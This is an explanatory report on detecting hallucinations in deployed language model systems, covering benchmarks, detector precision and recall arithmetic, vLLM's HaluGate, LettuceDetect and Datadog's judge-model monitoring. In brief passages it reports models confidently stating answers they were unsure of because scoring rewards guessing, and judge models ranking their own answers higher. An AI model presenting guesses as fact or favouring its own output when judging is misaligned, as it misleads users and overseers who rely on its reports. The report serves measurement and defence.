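# Hallucination detection in deployed language model systems: safety, legal compliance and user trust

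## What hallucination detection is and where it fits in a deployed system

Hallucination detection is the automated checking of a language model's output for statements that are false or that its sources do not support. A detector is any such check that scores or labels an answer, or part of one, as a likely hallucination. Large language models write by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, and the wrong sentences they produce are as fluent as the right ones. Banks, hospitals and law firms now provide these models to customers and staff, who often cannot tell which statements are wrong without looking them up.

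Researchers define hallucination slightly differently. In their research survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) include content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), of the Canadian bank CIBC, also include content that the context provided to the model does not support. For a deployed system, it helps to combine the two and define a hallucination as a statement that a language model presents as fact, rather than as a guess, but that is false or not supported by the source it should rest on.

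### False, unsupported, missing

Imagine a bank whose chat assistant answers customers' questions from the bank's fee schedule. Under the schedule, closing an account within 90 days of opening it costs $25, and sending the balance to another bank costs $20.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant for the Bank of Canada's policy rate, and it answers 4.25% when the rate is 5%. Pesaranghader and Li use these figures to show how a system can catch a false claim by fetching the central bank's latest rate, comparing it with the answer and flagging the mismatch.

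The assistant tells another customer, a student, that students pay no closing fee. The schedule lists no such exemption. The claim may be true, because the branches may waive the fee for students, but nothing in the model's source supports it and the bank has no reason to vouch for it.

A third customer wants to close a two-month-old account and move the money elsewhere. The assistant replies that closing the account costs $25. This is true and the schedule supports it, but the customer will pay $45 in total. An omission like this is not a hallucination, because the answer contains no wrong statement, and a detector that checks the answer's claims one at a time will pass it. Finding the omission requires starting from the source, working out what a complete answer needed to contain, and checking whether the answer contains it. In medical notes, a missing allergy can do as much harm as an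 invented one.

A claim is grounded, or supported, if it follows from the documents, records or tool results that the system gave to the model. A grounded claim can still be false. If the bank raised its closing fee from $25 to $40 in January and nobody replaced the old fee schedule, the answer "$25" would be grounded but wrong. If the model had learned the new fee elsewhere and answered "$40", it would be right, but a detector comparing its answer with the old schedule would flag it. A detector that checks answers against sources therefore depends on the bank's staff to keep those sources up to date.

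### Why models still hallucinate, and how often

Lamba and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination by stage: gaps and biases in the training data, the training process itself, and conditions at the time of use, such as an ambiguous question or the method of picking each next word. The stages interact. In one of their examples, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced fluent but invented prescriptions from incomplete clinical prompts.

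OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that tests scoring only accuracy give models an incentive to guess, which pushes them towards confident wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing always scores higher on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a point and "I don't know" still earns zero, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%. OpenAI proposes this second kind of scoring, which penalises confident errors and leaves room for abstention.

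One current benchmark that works that way is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rises with correct answers, falls with incorrect ones and is unaffected by refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of questions correct. The gap between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than the remaining 9%, for which it gave a partial answer or none.

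The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. The rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, which means that 4% of the responses it didn't get right were incorrect answers. A model that declined every question would score zero, so the rate doesn't show how much a model got right. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Artificial Analysis also removed the questions that models had largely mastered before it issued this version, so error shares will be higher than on ordinary questions.

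Hallucination rates reported by developers need as much care. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, the launch post temporarily showed 2% and 9.4% before OpenAI restored the original numbers. The company attributed such changes to noise between test runs and to corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Because these cases are unusually error-prone, OpenAI expects much lower rates in everyday use and warns against reading the results as production rates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the card gives "barely any details about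 the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Astra probably does hallucinate less than its predecessor, but the 4.2% figure is hard to apply to other settings.

Error rates also depend on what the tester counts. According to Aigazine, OpenAI reported that 0.8% of claims by the older GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are closer than they look, because if an answer makes seven or eight claims and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 6% of answers will contain an error. A vendor can honestly quote either number, but the larger is more relevant to a customer who receives whole answers.

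Newer models are not better on every measure. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions (those it must answer without looking anything up), so it gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In July, Anthropic had described "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A detector could catch cases like these if the model contains traces of the uncertainty that its wording leaves out.

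These figures don't measure how often a bank's assistant makes errors when answering from a fee schedule. A company can measure its own assistant's error rate only by having people check a sample of the assistant's answers.

### One question through the system

The customer with the two-month-old account types, "What will it cost me to close my savings account and move the money to another bank?"

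A small classifier can sort incoming messages, before the model answers, by how much scrutiny the answer will need. "Thanks, goodbye" needs none, a question about fees needs some, and a question about inheritance tax might go straight to an employee. The classifier cannot detect hallucinations, because the model has not written anything yet, but it is fast, uses little compute, and reserves the more demanding checks for the messages that need them.

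Next the system searches the bank's documents and gives the model the fee schedule along with the question, so that the model can answer from the schedule. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the search returns the schedule for business accounts by mistake, the model may answer faithfully from the wrong page, and a later comparison with that page will not reveal the error.

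During generation, a detector can use signals the customer never sees, such as the probabilities of the candidate next words or the activity in the network's inner layers, and it can stop an answer partway through. Only whoever runs the model has access to the inner layers, so a bank that rents a model from another company usually cannot use them. Pesaranghader and Li therefore see this method as suited to in-house teams. They also note that when a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high confidence, uncertainty measures based on the probabilities stay low and miss the error.

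Once the answer is complete, the system can compare it with the fee schedule before sending it to the customer. Some systems do this with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which decides whether a text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a claim. Others use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to assess another model's output. Both methods make the customer wait. Chat assistants commonly display words as the model produces them, so checking the finished answer means either giving up this live display or retracting text that the customer has already read.

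The delay and cost of a check depend heavily on the model used. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and $40 per million output tokens, with about 232 seconds before the first token of an answer. A check with 3,000 input tokens for the question, schedule and answer, and 1,000 output tokens, would cost 6.4 cents, or $6,400 for 100,000 answers, though at maximum effort the output would probably be much longer. At the median prices that Artificial Analysis gives for comparable models, $2 and $10, the same 100,000 checks would cost $1,600. Nearly four minutes is too long to make a customer wait for an answer about a $25 fee, so a live check needs a smaller model or a lower effort setting.

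Once an answer has been delivered, checking it no longer keeps the user waiting. The system stores the exchange, and a detector can check the whole log or a sample of it overnight. The detector can also use facts that were unavailable when the answer was given. Pesaranghader and Li distinguish measures that work immediately from those that need a known correct answer and so suit later evaluation. This monitoring can show the bank that its assistant keeps getting closing fees wrong, but it comes too late for a customer who has already acted on the answer.

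Employees can review answers before delivery or later in the log. An experienced employee will notice the missing $20 and may know that the schedule is out of date, which comparing each claim with that schedule would never reveal. Human review is by far the slowest of these checks, so a bank with heavy traffic can have employees review only a small share of its answers, and it can use a detector's flags to choose which ones.

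### What can follow a flag

Flagging a possible hallucination protects people only if the system acts on the flag, and each possible action has a drawback even when the detector is right.

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | The customer still receives the error; staff can trace its cause later | Some storage and an analyst's time |
| Label the answer | The customer gets a warning and has to do the checking | A sound answer loses credibility, and customers get used to ignoring labels |
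| Rewrite the answer | The customer gets a better answer after a longer wait, if the rewrite succeeds | A second model call costs money and may spoil a sound answer |
| Block the answer | The error never arrives, but neither does any help | The customer loses a good answer |
| Pass it to a person | An employee corrects it while the customer waits | The bank pays an employee to confirm what was already right |

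Unlike the other options, labelling has a value that depends on what the reader does next. The danger is overreliance, or acting on an AI answer that is wrong. A label should produce calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. A warning under every answer cannot do that, because it gives the reader no way to tell good answers from bad ones.

Pesaranghader and Li use a different response for each detection signal. When a model extracts data from financial documents and its predictions for a field such as the interest rate vary widely, a person checks that field. If the model gives an answer a low confidence score, the system searches documents or runs a further check before the user sees the answer. Answers that contradict one another get stricter validation. They also want each flag to lead to a diagnosis, because the right repair depends on the cause. If the assistant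 quotes an old fee because the file is out of date, retraining the model is expensive and doesn't fix the problem.

Wrong flags cause the most problems when the system responds by blocking the output or sending it to human review. In most deployments, most flags are wrong, and this has little to do with the quality of the detector.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

In a hypothetical month, the bank's assistant gives 100,000 answers, and 2,000 of them (2%) contain a hallucination.

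The bank's detector has a recall of 60%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, so it catches 1,200 of the 2,000 and misses 800. Its false positive rate, the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, is 5%, or 4,900 of the 98,000 sound answers. The detector therefore raises 6,100 flags, of which 1,200 are right. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, is 1,200 / 6,100, or about 20%.

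If the bank blocks every flagged answer, customers receive the other 93,900, which include the 800 misses. This cuts the error rate among the answers they receive from 2% to about 0.85%, but it also blocks 4,900 correct answers.

Most detectors produce a score, and the bank chooses a threshold above which an output is flagged. A stricter threshold is higher, so the detector flags fewer hallucinations and fewer correct outputs. The table shows how the same detector might behave at three settings. The last column assumes that an employee spends three minutes on each flag.

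| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Precision | Errors left among unflagged answers | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 15% | 1,600 | 14,700 | 10% | 0.48% | 815 hours |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 1,200 | 4,900 | 20% | 0.85% | 305 hours |
| Strict | 40% | 1% | 800 | 980 | 45% | 1.22% | 89 hours |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one spares 3,920 good answers and lets 400 more bad ones through. The better choice depends on how much harm a bad answer does. A bank that blocks answers about branch opening hours would probably choose the strict setting. For answers about drug doses, a hospital might pay for the 815 hours.

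Developers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random sound answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for the three settings above, and joining the points with straight lines, gives an area of about 0.86. That is a respectable score, yet four in five of the detector's flags at the middle setting are wrong, because precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are and AUROC does not.

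The same dependence makes a detector look more precise in testing than it will be in deployment. At its middle setting, the detector has a precision of 92% on a test set in which half the answers are bad, but only 20% in the bank's traffic. If the bank then switches to a better model and only 0.5% of answers are bad, the same detector catches 300 of the 500 bad answers and still flags 4,975 good ones, so its precision drops to about 6%. A reviewer who has to open about seventeen flagged answers to find one real error may well start to skim.

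Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the errors the detector missed. The bank can have employees read a random sample of unflagged answers, but at an error rate of 0.85%, a sample of 1,000 will contain eight or nine errors on average, and chance could easily make that five or twelve. A company that reports a precise recall figure for live traffic has either had people read a very large number of answers or taken the figure from a test set.

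## HaluGate: checking each answer against its sources before delivery

The bank in the previous section could compare each finished answer with its fee schedule before the customer sees it. HaluGate is an open-source detector that runs at this point. It is part of Semantic Router, a program from the vLLM project, which mainly develops software for running language models. Semantic Router sits between a company's applications and the models they use, chooses a model for each request and passes the answer back. Since every answer goes through it, the company can set up one check for all its applications and models. The team presented HaluGate in December 2025 and included it in the router's first major release, which vLLM (2026) announced on 5 January.

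### The Eiffel Tower example

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, the post that introduced HaluGate, follows a single question through the system. A user asks for the Eiffel Tower's construction date. The model calls a tool, meaning a program that looks something up for it, and the tool returns a short record: built 1887–1889, 330 metres high, located in Paris. The model then answers that the tower dates from 1950 and stands 500 metres tall. The lookup worked and the answer is still wrong, and a user who can see that a lookup took place has extra reason to believe it.

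HaluGate handles this with three small models: Sentinel, Detector and Explainer. Before the language model writes anything, Sentinel classifies the user's prompt as needing a fact check or not. A question about Einstein's birth date needs one, while a request for a poem about autumn or for help with Python code does not. Its model card, vLLM Semantic Router's *HaluGate Sentinel*, also lists opinion requests and pure maths among the prompts that need no check. Skipping these prompts saves computing time and prevents needless flags, since a poem contains many statements that no document supports. In the example, Sentinel rates the Eiffel Tower question 0.87, above its threshold of 0.6, so the router keeps a copy of the tool's record to use once the answer arrives.

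Detector then takes the record, the question and the answer as one continuous text. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder, which turns each token into a list of numbers reflecting the text on both sides of it and doesn't generate text. For each answer token, Detector computes p = σ(w·h + b), the estimated probability that the record does not support that token. Here h is the token's list of numbers, training has set w and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Detector scores all the answer tokens in a single pass, so it is much faster than a judge model that has to write out its verdict. The router flags tokens that score above 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones into spans, in this case "1950" and "500 meters". "Paris" passes because the record contains it.

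Explainer is an NLI classifier. It compares each flagged span with the record and gives one of three results:

- The record contradicts the span. HaluGate treats this as an error, with severity 4.
- The record neither supports nor contradicts the span. HaluGate calls it unverifiable, with severity 2.
- The record entails the span. Detector raised a false alarm, and HaluGate drops the flag.

Both spans in the example are contradictions. If the model had added a figure for annual visitors, which the record does not include, Explainer should have labeled the figure unverifiable.

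vLLM arrived at separate models after first trying to train a single one that sorted tokens into five classes, such as supported, contradiction and fabrication. That model reached an F1 score (explained below) of only 21.7%.

### What happens to a flagged answer

The router puts its findings in HTTP headers, the lines of metadata sent with every web response. For the Eiffel Tower answer, the headers show that the question needed checking and that HaluGate found a hallucination. They also list the flagged spans, the number of contradictions among them (two), and the highest severity (4). An application can use the headers to show a disclaimer or send the answer to an employee, but it will ignore them if its developers haven't written code to handle them.

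The administrator chooses one of four actions. The suggested uses in this table come from the project's documentation, vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*.

| Action | What the user receives | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| None | The wrong answer; the router only logs the finding | Silent monitoring |
| Header | The wrong answer, with a warning that only software can read | Development and monitoring |
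| Body | The wrong answer, with a warning in the text | Warnings for users |
| Block | An error message | High-stakes applications |

None of the four documented actions corrects the answer. vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design proposal from the same month as the launch, also sketched modes in which the model would revise its flagged spans or several models would cross-check one another, but the documented actions include neither.

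When Sentinel flags a question for checking but no tool or document search has returned anything, Detector has nothing to compare the answer with. The router then labels the answer "unverified factual response", which means only that HaluGate did not check it. Administrators can put this label in a header, in the text or only in the log, but the documentation lists no option to block the answer. A hospital that wanted to withhold every factual answer without a source would have to build that into its own application. HaluGate is off by default, and administrators switch it on separately for each category of request.

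### LettuceDetect, RAGTruth and the 59% figure

HaluGate's Detector follows the design of *LettuceDetect*, an earlier open-source tool. Kovács and Recski (2025) trained ModernBERT to label answer tokens as supported or hallucinated, using the same arrangement of context, question and answer as HaluGate. Their training data came from RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024), which contains 18,000 responses from six language models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, to three kinds of task: answering questions from web passages, describing businesses from structured data, and summarising news articles.

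Human annotators marked the exact words in each answer that the source did not support and wrote down why. In one source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The model's answer referred to the "highest 75%", and the annotator marked those two words as a conflict. Labels this detailed are expensive to produce, but they make it possible to train and test a detector that identifies particular unsupported words.

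vLLM reports that token-level detection alone achieves an F1 of 59%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. The larger of LettuceDetect's two models has a precision of 64.9% and a recall of 54.0% on RAGTruth, measured by how many characters its flagged spans share with the annotators' spans. The formula gives 58.9%. vLLM's own gloss on the 59%, that detection misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of flags are wrong, fits these numbers so closely that they are probably its origin. If so, the figure may flatter HaluGate slightly. vLLM describes its Detector as using the smaller, "base" version of ModernBERT, and the LettuceDetect model of that size scored 55.4%.

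The score also varies by task. The larger LettuceDetect model scored 64.4% on question answering and 60.0% on structured data, the task most similar to checking an answer against a tool's record. On news summaries, it scored 44.6% and found only 35% of the hallucinated text.

The same model had a precision of 80.4%, a recall of 78.1% and an F1 of 79.2% at the easier task of detecting whether an answer contains any error, rather than finding the exact words that are wrong. That F1 is well above the 63.4% that Kovács and Recski list for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt. The whole-answer score matters most to a company that blocks flagged answers, while the span score matters most to one that highlights doubtful words. *TruthLens* wrongly lists the whole-answer score, 79.22%, as LettuceDetect's token-level score, so anyone who relied on the proposal would expect far better highlighting than the tool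 delivers.

Even the whole-answer result looks worse at realistic error rates. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Faithful* that 43% of RAGTruth's answers contain a hallucination. If the test portion has the same rate, LettuceDetect's precision and recall imply that it flags about 14% of good answers. In the bank's month of 100,000 answers, 2,000 of them bad, it would catch about 1,560 bad answers and flag about 14,000 good ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

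### What the other two models add

vLLM's answer to the 59% is that Detector supplies the recall and Explainer supplies the precision, by removing false alarms. Explainer probably does help, but there is a limit to how much. It looks only at spans that Detector has already flagged, so it can never recover a miss. Suppose it removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag. Precision would rise to 100%, recall would stay at 54%, and F1 would be about 70%. A real NLI model also makes mistakes, and each time it wrongly decides that the record supports a hallucinated span, recall falls.

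HaluGate's default threshold lowers recall further. Kovács and Recski counted a token as hallucinated if it scored above 0.5, while HaluGate uses a stricter 0.8, so the same model's recall would be at most 54% at that setting too.

Whether a threshold of 0.8 is sensible depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a hallucination does λ times as much harm as raising a wrong flag, and p is the probability of a hallucination, then flagging does less harm on average when λp > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + λ). A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25, meaning that a wrong flag does four times as much harm as a miss. That weighting might suit a writing assistant but would not suit a hospital.

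*TruthLens* proposes lower thresholds for riskier fields, but its arithmetic is wrong. It puts λ for medicine at 10 to 100, which gives thresholds between 0.09 and 0.01 under the rule above, yet it recommends 0.3 to 0.5. Its formula also multiplies λ by (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of hallucinations, so the threshold drops as hallucinations become rarer and the system flags more sound text. An administrator would do better to test several thresholds on a labelled sample of the company's own answers, especially as Detector's scores may not be accurate probabilities.

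Sentinel's 96.4% accuracy is the best result in the launch post, but also the easiest to achieve. vLLM trained it on 50,000 prompts from 14 datasets to separate trivia and reading-comprehension questions from story prompts, code and opinion requests, which are easy to tell apart. Real messages often mix the two kinds. For example, "Write a friendly email explaining our account closing fees" is a writing task, but the email should contain many checkable facts. If Sentinel classes the request as creative, HaluGate doesn't check the answer.

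No one has published an accuracy figure for the three models working together. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), the team's full technical paper, lists tests of HaluGate's accuracy on standard benchmarks as still "under preparation". Judging by the individual models, a reasonable guess is that HaluGate flags about half of the hallucinated text in the answers it checks, or somewhat less.

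### Newer token-level detectors

ModernBERT accepts about 8,000 tokens at once, and contracts or clinical reports are often several times longer. A detector that cuts off the rest of a document misses any evidence there for or against a claim. Several members of the vLLM team therefore built a version that accepts 32,000 tokens, described in *Fast and Faithful*. When they only extended the limit, the model learned to predict from nearby words and neglect distant ones, so they trained it to fill in hidden words in the second half of a text using information found only in the first half.

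Liu and colleagues tested the new detector on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens. A language model had written the answers and, on request, inserted false statements in half of them. The new detector found 55% of the hallucinations, and the 8,000-token model found 6%. On short documents the new detector did worse, with a token-level F1 of 0.53 on RAGTruth against 0.62 for LettuceDetect. This looks like a real loss, though they call the scores "comparable". A company whose sources are all one-page records would be better off with the older model. On the long documents, the reported recall of 55% and F1 of 0.50 imply a precision of about 46%, so more than half of the new detector's flags were wrong.

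Hallucinated tokens are rare, and a common remedy for rare categories is to penalise the model more during training for missing them. The same paper reports that this raised recall but made the detector label many supported tokens as hallucinated. Adding training data in which nearly every answer was bad didn't help either, because the detector learned to predict hallucinations everywhere.

For the second version of LettuceDetect, its developer, KR Labs, built a benchmark with 74,285 new examples and trained two detectors on it. One is a small encoder, and the other is a model with about two billion parameters that generates a list of unsupported spans, with the type of each error and an explanation. The larger model's span F1 is 68.9% on the new benchmark, which isn't comparable with the 58.9% on RAGTruth. On whole answers in RAGTruth, KR Labs reports 81.8%, up from 79.2%. Semantic Router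 now supports both models. The larger one finds errors and sorts them by type in one step, which weakens the lesson that vLLM drew from its failed five-class model. However, generating text generally takes longer than a single pass through an encoder.

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the LettuceDetect method to Danish and Icelandic, using a language model to write answers with known errors instead of relying on human annotation. Other token-level work uses a model's internal states. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares those states with and without the retrieved documents.

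### How long the check takes

vLLM puts HaluGate's added delay at 76 to 162 milliseconds, and recommends it over a judge model, which by its estimate takes two to five seconds with GPT-4. The lower figure is the sum of four median times: 12 ms for Sentinel, 1 ms to extract the tool's record, 45 ms for Detector and 18 ms for Explainer. The upper figure is the sum of their 99th percentiles, the times that each step exceeds in only one case in a hundred: 28, 3, 89 and 42 ms.

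Adding percentiles this way does not give the 99th percentile of the total time. If the steps slow down independently, they will almost never all be slow for the same request, so the true value is probably below 162 ms. If a busy machine slows them all at once, the true value could be close to 162 ms. In either case, a request can take longer than 162 ms.

The calculation is optimistic for two other reasons. It includes Explainer's time for only one span, but the Eiffel Tower answer has two, so checking them one after the other raises the median total to 94 ms. An answer with ten flagged spans would take about 240 ms. The length of the source matters more. vLLM states that Detector takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of context and about 365 ms with 16,000, which is 20 ms for each additional thousand tokens. Extending that line back to zero tokens gives 45 ms, exactly the median used in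 the calculation, so the headline range seems to describe very short sources, like the Eiffel Tower record. With 16,000 tokens and one flagged span, the total would be nearly 400 ms.

Later measurements suggest even this may be too low on ordinary processors. Red Hat (2026), whose engineers contribute to the project, reports that the router's classifiers, including the one for hallucinations, now run on a model with 307 million parameters, about twice as many as ModernBERT-base. Liu and colleagues timed classifiers based on that model but not HaluGate as a whole, so the figures below are only a guide to its speed. The columns for the graphics processor, a high-end AMD chip, show the time for three classifiers running side by side.

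| Input length | Ordinary processor, one classifier | Graphics processor, one request | Graphics processor, 20 requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 120 ms | 19 ms | 142 ms |
| 4,096 tokens | 2,664 ms | 51 ms | 521 ms |
| 8,192 tokens | 9,656 ms | 105 ms | 1,058 ms |
| 16,384 tokens | not reported | 259 ms | 3,089 ms |

Checking 4,096 tokens on an ordinary processor, still the default in HaluGate's documentation, took about twenty times as long as the 125 ms reported in the launch post. The larger model and different software probably account for much of the difference. A company with long documents will want a graphics processor and should time the check under its own peak load.

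Sentinel is supposed to keep the average cost down. Liu and colleagues give the expected cost per question as

C(Sentinel) + f × (C(Detector) + k × C(Explainer)),

where f is the share of questions that need checking and k is the average number of flagged spans. The launch post claims that Sentinel saves 72.2% in workloads where about 35% of questions are non-factual. Skipping 35% of questions normally saves at most 35% of the checking. With the post's median times and one span per answer, checking every answer takes 64 ms on average, and using Sentinel first takes 12 + 0.65 × 64 = 54 ms, a saving of 16%. Reaching 72.2% would require Sentinel to skip nearly three quarters of the questions, or the skipped ones to come with far longer documents than the rest. Perhaps vLLM also counted factual questions for which no tool result exists, but the post credits the saving to Sentinel alone. The June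 2026 paper has a more believable version: 40% to 60% of questions skip the check, and at 50% the saving on Detector and Explainer is about half.

### Streaming

vLLM calls the added delay negligible next to the 5 to 30 seconds that a model typically needs to write an answer. This is fair if the user was going to wait for the complete answer anyway. Most chat assistants stream their answers word by word, however, and HaluGate's Detector needs the whole answer. In the gateway settings that vLLM Semantic Router's *Streamed ExtProc and immediate responses* gives as examples, the gateway holds back the response until it is complete and only then hands it to the router. For an answer that takes 20 seconds to write, the user looks at an empty screen for 20 seconds instead of perhaps one. The check accounts for a tenth of a second of that, and the loss of streaming for nearly all the rest.

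If the router streamed each answer to the user as it was generated, logging would be the only HaluGate action that still worked as before. HTTP headers are sent before the text, so the router would have to send them before it had a detection result. A warning at the top of the answer would also have to be sent too early, and blocking the answer would be pointless once the user had read the error.

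A compromise is to check each sentence as the model finishes it. *SentGuard* (2026) does this for unsafe content, with an average false positive rate of 7.4% on safe streamed text. For hallucinations, this approach has two difficulties. First, an unfinished answer can be ambiguous, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes for safety checks. For example, "Some guidebooks date the tower to 1950" looks wrong until the next sentence corrects the guidebooks. Second, the detector would have to process the source again for every sentence. With 4,000 tokens of context and a ten-sentence answer, that means ten passes of about 125 ms each instead of one, although the user would wait for only one at a time.

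Some products do not check streamed answers by default. According to its documentation, agentgateway, a gateway that can run in front of Semantic Router, does not run its own guardrails on streamed responses until the administrator enables them. A company can therefore install a check, test it on complete answers, and then launch a streaming chat window that bypasses it.

### Missing and wrong sources

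If a model states from memory that Einstein was born in 1900, and no tool has supplied the correct year, 1879, the answer passes through with the same "unverified" label as a correct one. An assistant without tools or documents gets this label on every factual answer, so the label is of little use there.

A wrong source is worse, because HaluGate then gives a false result without warning. Tool results, which vLLM calls "ground truth", can be as wrong as the bank's outdated fee schedule. Suppose the record for the Eiffel Tower had contained the year 1950, with the action set to "block". The user would receive the wrong date if the model repeated the record. If the model correctly answered 1889, Explainer would probably rate the answer a contradiction, at the highest severity, and the user would receive an error message.

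## Two production services: monitoring with a judge model and rewriting flagged answers

HaluGate checks an answer before the user sees it, but it can only warn about an error or block the whole answer. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, checks answers after users have received them and helps developers fix the cause. Like HaluGate, a service built at Microsoft checks text before delivery, but it then has a language model rewrite whatever it flags.

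### Datadog's judge

Datadog's customers send it a trace of each request, which records every step from the document search to the finished answer. The hallucination check uses the user's question, the context (the documents the search returned) and the answer. Developers have to mark which parts of their prompt are the question and which are the context. According to Datadog's *LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluator Templates*, the check does not run if any of the three is empty, so answers the model gives without retrieved documents are not checked.

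A judge model then compares the answer with the context. Biswas and Vernier explain in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge* why Datadog chose this method. It works for customers who rent a model and cannot inspect its internals. Regenerating each answer several times to test its consistency would often cost five to ten times as much. They also think small models like HaluGate's begin to fail when the context is long and the answer involves several layers of reasoning.

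Biswas and Vernier believe that language models are better at guided summarising than at complex reasoning, so their prompt makes the judge fill in a form. Eom and Biswas, in *Detect hallucinations in your RAG LLM applications with Datadog LLM Observability*, show a case in which an assistant gave the return fee for a couch as $50 when the context said $200. For each disagreement like this, the judge copies out the relevant words from the context and from the answer, then picks a label:

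- A contradiction goes directly against the context, as the $50 fee does.
- An unsupported claim has no basis in the context, like the bank assistant's statement that students pay no closing fee.
- An agreement withdraws the objection, because the judge sometimes finds, after copying out both quotes, that they match.

Ordinary code reads the form and decides whether to flag the answer. Datadog always flags contradictions. Customers can choose to flag unsupported claims too, which Datadog recommends for sensitive uses.

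Software can force a model to follow a form exactly by giving zero probability to every token that would break the format. This can make the model reason less well, so Datadog splits the work into two calls. In the first, the judge works through the form in free text, with instructions to criticise its own reasoning and consider other interpretations. In the second, a smaller model copies the result into the strict format. The prompt also calls the context "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer", so that the judge treats the context as the authority. Because of this, an outdated fee schedule in the context will mislead the judge just as it misleads HaluGate.

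### Test results and newer judges

Datadog compared its prompt with one from Patronus AI, which makes a rival detector, running both on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On HaluBench, where a language model created the bad answers by altering good ones, Datadog reports an F1 of 84.4% for its own prompt and 86.2% for Patronus AI's. On RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally, Datadog's prompt scored higher, with 81.0% against 77.7%. RAGTruth is closer to real use, so its results should count for more. Still, LettuceDetect, a far smaller model, scored 79.2% there, although it had the advantage of training on RAGTruth data.

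The F1 scores hide a large difference in false alarms. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that 34.9% of RAGTruth's test answers contain a hallucination. Combined with Datadog's precision and recall, this implies that its prompt wrongly flags about 12% of good answers and Patronus AI's about 4%. (LettuceDetect's rate on this basis is about 10%, lower than the 14% implied by the 43% share for RAGTruth as a whole.)

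Datadog's customers now choose the judge model themselves, so the GPT-4o figures may not describe what they run. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested the much newer GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the bad answers but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones. They also tested decision models, which return a fixed label with a probability instead of writing text. The decision model Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones. The table applies all these rates to the bank's month of 100,000 answers, 2,000 of them bad.

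| Judge | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Datadog's prompt | 1,670 | 11,800 | 12% |
| GPT-4o, Patronus AI's prompt | 1,360 | 3,800 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1,880 | 28,200 | 6% |
| Perplexity Decider | 1,370 | 3,100 | 30% |

GPT-6 Sol had to give its verdict without an explanation, and it might be more selective with Datadog's two-step prompt. Even so, a stronger judge does not automatically raise fewer false alarms. Based on the study's totals, checking the bank's answers for a month would cost about $410 with GPT-6 Sol (about 0.41 cents per answer) and about $3.40 with Perplexity Decider. GPT-6 Sol took two seconds per answer, and Perplexity Decider took a third of a second.

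### Biases of judge models

Judge models tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the authorship hidden. To account for differences in answer quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, and scoring criteria did not remove the effect.

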